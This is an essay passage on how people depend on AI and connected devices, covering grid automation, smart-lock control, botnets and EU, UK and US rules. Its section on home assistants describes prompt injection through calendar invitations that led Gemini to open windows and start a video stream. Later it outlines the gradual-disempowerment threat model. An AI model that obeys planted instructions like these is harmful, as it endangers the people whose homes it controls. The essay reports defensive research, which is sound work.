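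Power grid operators use AI mostly for advice, such as forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, and people in control rooms decide which power stations to run. Older equipment without AI already acts alone where a person would be too slow, as when a relay cuts off a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Water companies mainly use AI to predict demand and find leaks, while conventional controllers run the pumps to targets that staff set. Telecoms companies give software more direct control, for example to adjust antennas or put transmitters to sleep at night, because a bad choice does little harm and is easy to reverse. The software in a driverless taxi directly controls something dangerous, but the taxi can usually pull over if something goes wrong. Human air traffic controllers still direct aircraft, which have no such option in flight.

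A system that is meant only to advise can end up making the decisions without anyone changing the rules. The analysts who worked with Claude Code usually followed the option it favoured, even though they were not under the pressure and fatigue of an operator handling an alarm at night.

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, have jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. *Principles* advises operators to understand AI's risks, check whether a given use is justified, set up governance, keep testing the models, maintain human oversight, and include AI in their emergency plans. It warns in particular about models becoming less accurate as the equipment changes, known as drift, and about AI leading to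 bypasses of safety procedures. Operators are not required to follow the guidance.

### Attackers, defenders and the speed of repair

AI has made attackers more capable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. A real, well-defended company would be harder to enter, because the test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave them extra access.

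Defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before criminals do. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 newly recorded software vulnerabilities by mid-November, a rise that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies the number they exploit has roughly doubled. Finding flaws is quicker than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public list, which shows 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers.

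Cyberattacks already reach physical equipment, through hijacked household devices or a company's own controls. In October 2026, attackers reportedly disrupted the refrigeration systems of about 700 French supermarkets and spoiled food, according to Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026*.

Operators therefore face a tradeoff in how quickly they install updates. More flaws are a reason to update every machine at once, before attackers can exploit them. But CrowdStrike's faulty update went everywhere at once. Releasing updates in stages would limit such damage, but it leaves the last machines unprotected for longer, and an attacker who learned of a flaw from the update itself could use that time to attack them.

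### Practice, rules and the electricity comparison

Defenders of automation reply that operators can practise working without it. In December 2015, attackers took over the controls of grid companies in western Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the switches still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

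Hospitals have had similar experiences with worse results. *When all computers shut down* describes a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital whose staff went back to paper records and handwritten orders. They kept patients safe, but they stopped everything except life-saving procedures, and ambulances took mild and moderate trauma cases elsewhere whenever possible. Paper worked because the hospital was handling far less work and other hospitals' computers were still running. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful attack at more than 24 days, much longer than most drills.

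Regulators can also require a fallback. North American grid operators must keep plans for restarting the grid after a total blackout and train their staff to carry them out. The European Union requires banks to plan how they would stop using a technology supplier that supports a critical function. Such rules also remove the competitive penalty for keeping spare staff, since every firm bears the cost. But a written plan is weak evidence that the fallback would work. A regulator would learn more by having an ambulance service switch off its software for an hour at a quiet time, with extra staff standing by.

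The last reply compares this dependence with our dependence on electricity. People have depended on electricity for about a century, and a long blackout kills, yet nobody thinks that the grid rules them. I find this convincing against the claim that dependence alone amounts to subordination. The companies that supply electricity make the decisions, not the electricity itself, and laws determine whom those companies must serve and often what they may charge. Similar laws could work for AWS or Microsoft, whose customers depend on them in much the same way.

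Manual control is a less reliable fallback when software makes the decisions. During a shortage, a grid operator has to choose which districts lose power, and people can argue about that choice because a person can explain it. Suppose an AI system drew up the list of districts every few seconds from thousands of measurements, and no one in the control room could produce a workable list herself. The operator could still turn the system off, but then she would have no list, and if she left it on, she couldn't judge the list it gave her.

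## Who controls a connected object

The manufacturer of a connected lock keeps control of several of the parts that determine whether it opens, even though the buyer owns the hardware and most people assume that the buyer controls the lock. The seventh step of the chain holds if manufacturers and service providers keep this kind of control over most of the objects people live with.

### The parts of a smart lock

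Suppose Priya, having found her dishwasher, fits a smart lock to her front door. A typical one works like this:

| Part | What it does | Who can read it | Who can change it or turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detect whether the bolt is out and which code someone typed | Priya, through the app; the manufacturer, if the lock uploads its log | Priya, by taking out the batteries |
| Processor | Runs the firmware and drives the motor | The manufacturer | Nobody, short of replacing the lock |
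| Firmware | The built-in program that sets how the lock responds to a code or signal | The manufacturer, which seldom publishes it | The manufacturer |
| App | Lets Priya open the door and give out codes from her phone | Priya and the manufacturer | The manufacturer; the app store can also remove it |
| Cloud service | Passes on commands when Priya is away, and stores her account and the log | The manufacturer; police with a legal order | The manufacturer, or the company that rents it servers |
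| Update channel | Delivers new firmware | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, or a thief with its signing key |

The update channel matters most, because new firmware can change how every other part works. To update a well-made lock, the manufacturer computes a signature for the new firmware using a secret number, its private key. Its server sends the firmware and signature to the lock, which checks the signature against a matching public key built in at the factory and installs the firmware only if the two fit. This stops burglars from installing their own firmware, but it also stops Priya from installing hers. She can give the dog walker a code or unscrew the lock from the door, but she can't change how the lock works.

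A manufacturer's control over a connected car can help the driver. In 2018 Consumer Reports found that Tesla's Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour. Within days Tesla sent new braking software to the cars over the internet, and the distance fell to 133 feet. Tesla can use the same connection to remove features.

### What can happen after the sale

A manufacturer sells a connected lock once but has to run servers and write security updates for as long as people use it. If it earns $40 on each lock and spends $5 a year supporting it, support uses up the profit after eight years, though the bolt may last for thirty. The manufacturer can then pay for support out of new sales, charge the owner, earn money from her data, or end the service.

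In 2022 BMW offered British drivers heated seats for £15 a month in cars that already had the heating elements installed. It dropped the idea the next year after complaints. In 2020 the motoring site Jalopnik reported that Tesla had remotely switched off $8,000 worth of driver-assistance features in a used Model S after an audit. Tesla had sold the car to a dealer, and the next buyer had paid for it as advertised with those features. Tesla restored them once the story spread. Both companies backed down after publicity, which few people can count on when a doorbell loses a feature.

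Insteon, an American maker of connected lights and switches, shut down its servers without warning in April 2022. The wall switches still worked by hand, but customers lost remote control and many of their schedules. Some moved their devices to Home Assistant, free software that runs on a computer in the owner's house without the manufacturer's cloud. This required devices that other software could operate, which an owner can rarely judge from the box. That June a group of customers bought the company and restarted the servers. Owners can also lose control while the manufacturer is still in business. During the AWS failure of October 2025, some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds could not adjust the temperature, and the company had to add Bluetooth control.

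A connected object can pass its owner's data to others even when it is working properly. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a driver near Seattle, whose insurance had risen by 21 per cent, asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file. It listed 640 trips that he and his wife had made in their Chevrolet, with times, distances and instances of hard braking. General Motors had collected the records through the car's connected services, and many drivers did not know they had enrolled. Amazon, which owns the doorbell company Ring, told a US senator in 2022 that it had given police footage without the owners' consent 11 times so far that year, citing emergencies.

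### Television boxes that work for strangers

People who had no part in the sale can also take control of insecure objects. A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices that one operator commands, often to carry out a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with more traffic than it can handle. According to Teschler, the Mirai botnet used household routers and cameras to take down several major websites in 2016. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) puts the botnet's size at 600,000 devices.

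Botnets have since grown much larger. Cloudflare, which filters attack traffic for websites, estimated that a botnet called Aisuru had between 1 and 4 million devices in late 2025. Aisuru and the related botnet Kimwolf took over more than 2 million Android devices, mostly off-brand televisions, and were behind a record attack of 31.4 terabits a second that lasted 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News (2026). If 2 million devices had shared that load equally, each would have sent about 16 megabits a second, roughly the data rate of a 4K film, and its owner would probably not have noticed.

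In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Cloudflare counted 805 attacks above one terabit a second in the second quarter and 251 in the third, and suggests that the operation may explain the fall. I doubt that it is the whole explanation, because the 805 attacks also came after the operation. Attacks of all sizes were about three times as common in the third quarter as a year earlier, and 96 per cent ended within ten minutes. Cloudflare's software blocks them without waiting for a person.

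Estimates of the largest botnet vary by source. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* reports that the largest botnet tracked by the security firm Qrator Labs grew from 1.33 million devices to 13.5 million in roughly a year. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes a botnet of over 10 million devices that carried malicious software before anyone plugged them in.

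Manufacturers can misuse the devices they sell. In November 2026 Google and its partners shut down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google traced the botnet to the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, which had sold access to criminals who routed strangers' internet traffic through the owners' home connections and faked views of advertisements. Videostrong got past Google's security tests by loading the harmful software only after a customer first switched the box on. IT-Online's *Set-top box botnet hit more than 41 000 SA homes* (2026) notes that owners received no notice and could not opt out.

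Owners still can't fully remove the backdoor. Google took down the servers that controlled it, but it is part of the firmware and, if deleted, reinstalls itself at every restart, according to invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026). The only remedies are a fix from the manufacturer or the maker of the underlying platform, or a new box. Careful shoppers might not have avoided it, because it also turned up in boxes that Google had certified.

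### Thermostats and the power grid

Unlike a hijacked camera, a hijacked water heater can draw a lot of power. Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If demand jumps, generators slow down, and if they slow too much, protective equipment disconnects them. Soltan and colleagues simulated an attacker switching on many such devices at once. On a small model grid, a 30 per cent rise in demand disconnected every generator. On a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1 per cent rise overloaded some lines, whose failure overloaded others, until 86 per cent of demand went unmet.

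The simulations assumed that the attacker already controlled enough devices in the right region, and their results depend on how the model represents a grid's defences. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, modelled the protective equipment in more detail on a large North American grid. They found that an attack could still cut off some customers or split the grid, but that the protections would prevent a total blackout. One of those protections automatically cuts off a limited number of customers so that the remaining demand matches supply. Soltan's group at Princeton has since developed algorithms for making grids more resilient to such attacks (Princeton University, 2019). The 2018 study is therefore better evidence that household devices now affect the grid's security than that a botnet could black out a country.

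Power companies can use the same connection openly. During a heatwave in August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado could not turn down their smart thermostats for several hours. They had joined a scheme that paid them a small sum to let the company adjust their cooling when power was short. Turning up 22,000 thermostats a little is much better than a blackout, and the customers had agreed to it, though several told reporters that they had not understood what they had signed.

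### Assistants with access to the house

Until recently, a voice assistant mostly matched a spoken phrase to one command. Amazon and Google now use large language models to interpret requests, so one loosely worded request can lead to several actions. Google's *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home* suggests asking the assistant, on the way out, to lock up and turn off the lights. BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* explains that users of Amazon's Alexa+ can describe an evening routine aloud, such as locking the door at ten and turning the heating down, and the assistant sets it up and runs it every night. Alexa+ may also recommend routines. It can therefore act unasked within a routine the user has accepted, but otherwise it mostly makes suggestions.

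Carmakers have given AI control in smaller steps. Tesla added the chatbot Grok to its cars in July 2025 but did not let it give the car any commands. That December, Tesla began letting Grok set destinations.

A language model reads its user's request and other people's text in the same way, which can let outsiders control devices in the user's home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes tests of this on Google's Gemini assistants, using the researchers' own accounts and appliances. An attacker sends a calendar invitation or email that contains hidden instructions. When the user later asks an ordinary question, such as what is on today, the assistant reads those instructions along with the rest and may follow them. The researchers got the assistant to open windows, switch on a boiler and start a video stream of the user. The attacker needed only a laptop and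 the victim's email address.

They then rated each threat by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy, and by how easily someone could carry it out. An open window counts as severe because a burglar might climb in. They rated 73 per cent of the threats as high to critical risk. The researchers chose which threats to include, so this figure isn't the share of home assistants at risk. Google learned of the work in February 2025 and added defences, including software that looks for planted instructions and a prompt asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

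People who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider version of the problem, in which an assistant with cameras and microphones mistakes something in the room, such as a line of television dialogue, for an instruction. The assistant must choose between acting, blocking and checking with the user. An assistant that never acted would be useless but still right in 82 per cent of the test cases, so the paper measures safety and usefulness separately.

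Limiting what the assistant can reach is simpler. Home Assistant's own connection for language models covers only devices the owner has chosen to expose, and excludes administrative tasks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) found this too narrow for its experiments and instead gave an agent the access of a privileged user, though it excluded critical devices and the owner could revoke the access at once. Designers of commercial assistants also have a reason to allow wide access, since an assistant that can do more is easier to sell. An agent with wide access should also notice when something is wrong, such as a heater left on in an empty house. *SmartBench* (2026) points out that earlier research on home assistants had neglected this ability.

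### Whether objects train their owners

Some critics worry less about who sends the commands than about how living with connected objects for years changes people. Adam Greenfield, a designer and writer, warned in *Everyware* (2006) that computing built into everyday surroundings would be hard to notice and even harder to refuse, and argued that people should always be able to opt out. In *Radical Technologies* (2017) he discussed Amazon's Dash Button, which a customer could stick to the washing machine and press to order more detergent. The button saved a few minutes, but it also removed a chance to compare brands or decide that there was enough detergent already.

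The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger developed a fuller version of this argument in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018). Their everyday example is the "I agree" button on a website. Nobody has time to read the terms, so clicking is sensible each time, but after thousands of clicks people respond to the button automatically, much as a simple machine responds to a signal. Frischmann also describes his young son's delight at being chosen to wear an activity tracker at school, and his own fear that the tracker would teach children to accept being watched. If devices shape what people want, customers' satisfaction is weak evidence that the devices serve them, because the devices may have produced it. Frischmann and Selinger therefore want people to have a freedom to be off, meaning places and times without this kind of engineering.

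People have obeyed their devices less than the argument suggests. Pritoni, Meier and colleagues (2015) found that about 40 per cent of people with programmable thermostats did not use the programming features, and that 33 per cent had overridden them. In two field experiments, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) put smart thermostats into randomly chosen homes and followed energy use for 18 months. Engineers had predicted a saving, but the researchers found little evidence of one, and usage records showed that the occupants' own adjustments had undone it. Bloomberg reported in 2021, from internal Amazon documents, that in some years 15 to 25 per cent of new Alexa users had stopped using it by their second week.

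Amazon stopped selling Dash Buttons in 2019 and then stopped accepting orders from the ones people already had. This supports the view that companies hold the power over connected objects, since Amazon could end even a well-established habit of using the buttons with one decision.

Most of the evidence of neglect, though, predates assistants based on language models, which remove one cause of it. Many people ignored programmable thermostats because programming them was tedious, and describing a routine aloud is not. TechRadar's *Alexa is done waiting for the agentic AI future* reports Amazon's figures that people use Alexa+ two to three times as much as the original Alexa and that smart-home interactions are up by more than 50 per cent. If both figures count use in the same way, control of the home has grown more slowly than other uses, and its share of Alexa use has fallen by a quarter to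 a half. Amazon is still widening what Alexa+ can control. *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) describes an update that adds smart-home features, outside services and payment options.

I find the evidence for the companies' power stronger than the evidence that devices train people's habits, at least in homes where people chose their own devices. The argument that people use these devices freely is much weaker when somebody else chose them. A driver whose insurer sees her braking record has a reason to brake differently, even if she dislikes the app. A tenant can't remove a lock that belongs to her landlord. In 2019 tenants of a Manhattan building sued to get ordinary metal keys after their landlord fitted smart locks that could be opened with a phone app. The landlord agreed to provide the keys in a settlement.

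## Rules for connected objects

The Manhattan tenants got their metal keys through a settlement that bound one landlord. Legislators have since written rules that bind every company selling connected objects in a given market, and the European Union has gone furthest. Legislators were mostly concerned with hackers, privacy and faulty goods, so their rules can protect an owner well and still leave her little say over what the object does.

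### Is it safe from attack, and for how long?

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, covers almost any hardware or software that can connect to a device or network, except cars, aircraft and medical devices, which have their own rules. Manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and must fix new ones with free updates throughout a support period. This period must match the time people are likely to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the product will wear out sooner. Buyers must be able to see the month and year it ends.

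A lock that people keep for 15 years should get 15 years of updates. The manufacturer decides how long to provide updates, but it has to record its reasons, and the European Commission can set longer minimums for whole categories of products if support proves inadequate.

The Act is taking effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and any severe security incident, within 24 hours of learning of it, with a fuller notice due within 72 hours. The duties on design and support begin on 11 December 2027 and have not been postponed so far. EU agencies repeated both dates in November after a wave of cyberattacks, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). By contrast, ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* reports a provisional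 deal to delay the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, until 2 December 2027.

Manufacturers send their reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. It opened on time but with gaps, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). The legal deadlines run from the moment a manufacturer becomes aware of an exploited flaw, but the platform has no field for that time, so officials can't tell from the platform alone whether a company reported in time. The platform also counts 48 hours from the early warning to the fuller notice. A company that sends its warning two hours after becoming aware of the flaw therefore sees a deadline at hour 50, although the law gives it until hour 72.

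National authorities will enforce the Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. Authorities can also run "sweeps", in which they check a whole type of product at once and may buy samples under a false identity. Sweeps could matter for products like the Videostrong television boxes. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* explains that manufacturers of ordinary products may certify their own compliance. A company that sells access to its customers' homes would presumably sign a false certificate. An inspector who bought a box in a shop and switched it on could catch malware that loads only after the sale.

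The Cyber Resilience Act classes smart locks, home assistants and baby monitors as "important" products. Manufacturers may certify these products themselves only if they follow an approved technical standard. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. The standards are late for anyone planning a product now. *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes drafts that national bodies could comment on until the autumn. *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (European Commission) lists further standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the deadline.

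The Act exempts products that manufacturers put on the market before 11 December 2027 from everything except the reporting duty, unless someone substantially modifies them later. Most of the 21 billion connected objects now in use will therefore never come under its support rules. An older EU rule on radio equipment has required basic protections in new internet-connected devices since August 2025, but it does not set a support period.

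Britain's regime is simpler and already in force. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers may not ship devices with shared or easily guessed default passwords, which a criminal could use to log in, as Carla V explains in *Smart devices* for the UK's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also publish a way to report flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The detailed regulations, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), define this support period as a minimum length of time with an end date but do not set a minimum number of years, so a company that promises one year of updates and states this clearly meets this requirement.

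The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules and sets out its powers in *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024). Penalties can reach £10 million or 4 per cent of global revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2025). Since December 2025 Britain has also recognised Japanese and Singaporean security labels as a way to comply. Australia adopted the same three duties from March 2026, and PYMNTS reports that the Australian government can order companies to stop selling a product or to recall it.

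The United States has chosen a voluntary cybersecurity label, the Cyber Trust Mark. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees the scheme, and private administrators run it. UL Solutions, the first lead administrator, withdrew after the FCC's chairman investigated its connections to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). FCC (2026) announced ioXt as the replacement in April. In August the agency was still adding administrators and inviting more to apply, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026).

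### Do manufacturers comply?

*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest series of evidence. It covers whether 491 manufacturers of popular devices give security researchers any way to report a flaw. Fewer than 10 per cent did in 2018, 35.6 per cent in 2024 and 40.5 per cent in 2025. Only 27.7 per cent also said how quickly they would respond, which is the test Panesar and colleagues use for compliance with the British rule. If the trend continued in a straight line, every manufacturer would have a way to report flaws in about 2040, though Panesar and colleagues expect the EU's Act to speed things up.

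New companies lower the average. Of the 68 manufacturers that joined the list in 2025, 16 (24 per cent) had a reporting policy, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. Even if a regulator persuaded every established brand to adopt one, it would still have to persuade the companies that join each year.

The results are better for popular manufacturers sold in shops. The researchers sampled up to 15 of these at each of 15 retailers. At nine retailers more than 80 per cent of those sampled had a policy, and at three British ones all of them did. John Moor, who runs the IoT Security Foundation, calls this the direct effect of the British law. This is plausible because the law also binds retailers, but popular products tend to come from large brands, which are more likely to have a policy anyway. A company can also publish an email address without fixing anything. Panesar and colleagues treat a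 missing policy as a warning sign but do not claim that a published one proves good security.

The consumer group Which? checked support periods within days of the British law taking effect. STV News' *Big tech brands selling customers short on security* reports that 59 per cent of brands had a clear policy, 18 per cent an unclear one and 23 per cent none in public. Some offered only a year of updates, according to Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?*. American shoppers got less information that year. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, checked the web pages of 184 connected products and found no stated update period for 163 of them. The two checks used different methods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the British law had some effect.

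The big fines do not appear to have been used. OPSS's published list of enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 has headings for construction products and product safety but none for the security of connected products. OPSS may have dealt with offenders by letter without making this public. British ministers must publish a review of the regulations by the end of April 2029.

A security fix protects only those who install it, even if it is released promptly. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45 per cent of companies that manage computer systems for others took more than three months to apply critical updates. For household objects, the Cyber Resilience Act addresses such delays by making automatic security updates the default where they suit the product.

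### Who may use its data?

Until recently the manufacturer held whatever a connected object recorded and decided who else could see it. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives the user, whether owner or renter, free access to the data the object generates and lets her have the manufacturer share it with a company of her choice. A driver can have her car's fault records sent to an independent garage, for example. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it uses non-personal data itself, and personal data remains subject to EU privacy law. Since 12 September 2026 manufacturers have also had to design new products so that users can access the data directly, where relevant and technically feasible.

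The Act bars anyone from using the data to build a competing product, and the largest platforms, such as Amazon and Google, can't receive it through this route. National authorities enforce the Act, and each country sets its own penalties. Privacy regulators can fine companies up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for misusing personal data.

The contract is the weak point of these rules, because a manufacturer can put its permission to use the data into the setup terms, which hardly anyone reads. The owner's right to send the data elsewhere is stronger, because it gives her an option besides agreeing.

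The United States has no general law of this kind and mostly acts after problems occur. After the revelations about insurers and drivers' trip records, the FTC barred General Motors for five years from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies.

### Who pays when it does harm?

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers argued about whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, and any online service that a product needs to work. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

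The new directive also covers what a company does after the sale. Suppose a thermostat's new firmware turns off the heating during a frost, and a burst pipe ruins the floor. Under the old directive, the manufacturer could argue that the thermostat had no defect when it left the factory. That defence now fails if the defect came from an update the manufacturer controlled, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

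People have to go to court to enforce the directive, as no regulator imposes fines under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files caused by products put on the market after 9 December. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. If the same update only locked the owner out for a weekend, she could not use the directive to recover her hotel bill, and it wouldn't help a shopper whose AI agent bought the wrong dishwasher. For physical damage, though, it works like the yearly charge in the two-firm game, because a manufacturer that lets software act without a person's approval now bears more of the cost of the software's mistakes.

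### Who may supply it?

Governments increasingly worry that a foreign supplier, or the state behind it, could use software updates as a weapon. The US Commerce Department has banned the sale of new passenger cars from model year 2027 if their connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia. The ban extends to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. Violators risk a civil penalty of roughly $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and deliberate violations can be crimes.

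In March 2026 the FCC went further with home routers and stopped approving new models made in any foreign country unless the defence or homeland security department clears them. Shops can still sell models that were already approved, and households can keep the routers they own. The FCC also had to issue a temporary waiver so that existing routers could keep receiving updates, because otherwise the rule would have left millions of homes less secure.

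The EU has so far only proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, which would let the European Commission restrict suppliers it considers high-risk. InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026) describes a joint letter in which trade bodies for telecoms, cars, cloud computing and electricity distribution ask for evidence of risk before any ban. They propose that restrictions based on a supplier's identity apply only to parts the supplier can still access, update or influence after installation.

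This distinction is sensible, because a Chinese-made motor with no network link can't receive an order from China, while a foreign company that can replace a car's firmware could in principle stop the car on the motorway. But the same test would apply to every domestic manufacturer that keeps an update channel, and none of these measures limits what those companies can do, even though an American driver who loses a feature is harmed just as much when the carmaker is American.

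### Can it bind its owner to a contract?

In January 2019 the higher regional court in Munich ruled against Amazon's Dash Button in a case brought by a consumer organisation. German law, following an EU directive, requires online sellers to show the product and price immediately before the customer orders, and to make clear on the order button that ordering costs money. The Dash Button showed neither the product's details nor the price. The court also rejected terms that let Amazon send a different product or charge a different price from the one the customer had originally chosen.

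The same reasoning applies to objects that place their own orders. If Priya lived in Munich and her dishwasher bought its own tablets, she would not see a price before each order, because most dishwashers have nowhere to show one. The seller could have the dishwasher send each order to her phone for confirmation, or sell her a subscription with the price and quantity fixed in advance. Either way, she agrees to the terms before she owes anything. Since June 2026, EU sellers have also had to provide an online function for cancelling within the 14-day cooling-off period, which covers most goods.

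In the United States, almost every state has adopted a uniform act under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program can avoid the result if the program gave her no chance to correct it and she reports it promptly. This rule protects someone who presses a button twice, but not someone whose dishwasher orders too much on its own.

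When both sides of a deal use software, courts still look for a person's state of mind. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The losing side argued that the price was an obvious mistake. The court considered what the author of the winning side's program knew when he wrote it, and found no sign that he was trying to exploit such an error.

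### What do the rules cost?

DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade body, calls the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act "the most consequential compliance burdens for European industry". In 2022 the European Commission estimated that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act would cost up to about €29 billion, or some 2 per cent of the market's yearly turnover of about €1,485 billion. It expected companies to save €180 billion to €290 billion a year through fewer and smaller incidents. The Commission was defending its own bill, and the estimated saving depends on guesses about the attacks the Act would prevent, but even a tenth of that saving would cover the cost within two years. More recently the Commission has argued that AI models able to find security flaws make the Act more urgent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity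 demands*.

The average cost understates the burden on small companies. Writing security updates for one model of lock costs about the same however many locks the company sells. If the updates cost $300,000 a year for five years, the total is $1.5 million, or $3 per lock for a company that sells 500,000 and $150 per lock for one that sells 10,000. The smaller company will probably stay out of the market, leave it, or rent its software from a larger company.

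Some of the companies that leave deserve to, since many hijacked devices came from manufacturers that never supplied a fix. But with fewer suppliers, more homes depend on the same firmware, which raises the risk that one flaw will affect many of them at once. The supplier bans would also tend to reduce the number of suppliers. The trade bodies warn that excluding openly released AI models because of their country of origin could leave Europe dependent on a few proprietary models from outside the EU.

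### Which rules give the owner control?

Few of these rules address subordination directly. The table lists the powers an owner might want and, for each, the law that comes closest to granting it.

| Power | Nearest legal right | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a person | Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027: a contact point that goes beyond automated tools | The person who answers may be unable to change anything |
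| Refuse an update | Cyber Resilience Act: a simple way to turn off automatic security updates | The manufacturer may stop serving an out-of-date object |
| Repair it | EU repair directive, in force nationally since July 2026 | Covers dishwashers and phones, but not locks or thermostats |
| Install other software | US copyright exemptions for routers, televisions and voice assistants | Owners may break the digital lock, but nobody may sell them the tools |
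| Override an AI system | AI Act, for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and power grids | The power belongs to the organisation using the system |
| Run it offline | No general right | |

The repair directive would help Priya with her dishwasher. The manufacturer has to repair it at a reasonable price even after the guarantee ends, and may not use software to block independent repairers unless it has a legitimate reason. The directive's list of products does not include her lock, which she would miss more than the dishwasher.

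The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, where feasible, to send security updates separately from updates that change features. This technical clause may matter more than it appears to, because an owner could then accept a security fix without losing a feature she paid for. Today she often has to accept both or leave the object unsafe.

The Act does less for someone whose manufacturer goes out of business. Insteon would have had to warn its customers before closing, but it could still have switched off its servers, since the duty to supply security updates doesn't require a company to keep a service running. The Act does require products to protect their essential functions, even after an incident. A regulator could read this to mean that a lock must open and a heated bed must turn off while the cloud service is down. But each manufacturer determines how the requirement applies through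 its own risk assessment, so a company could conclude that control by phone is a convenience rather than an essential function.

Owners can get some independence from manufacturers by choosing products that support Matter, a standard backed by Amazon, Apple and Google. Matter devices take commands over the home's own network, and another company's software can control them. But manufacturers decide whether to support Matter and which functions to offer through it.

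Legislators could base an offline rule on ETSI EN 303 645, the European security standard from which Britain took its three duties. It already recommends that household devices keep working locally when they lose their network connection. Britain made the rules on passwords, the reporting route and the support period compulsory but left this recommendation out. Requiring it for locks, heating and lights would cost manufacturers little, because checking a code or reading a temperature doesn't require a data centre. The rule would be harder to apply to voice assistants, because the models that interpret their owners' requests usually run on remote servers.

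## Whether lost influence could be won back

A parliament that wanted locks and heaters to work offline could pass such a rule next year. The eighth step of the chain holds if parliaments, voters and owners can no longer use powers like this, or if using them no longer changes anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any machine seizing power. They make six linked claims:

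1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting or boycotting, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If machines take over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, machines will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
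5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

### Why states listen to their citizens

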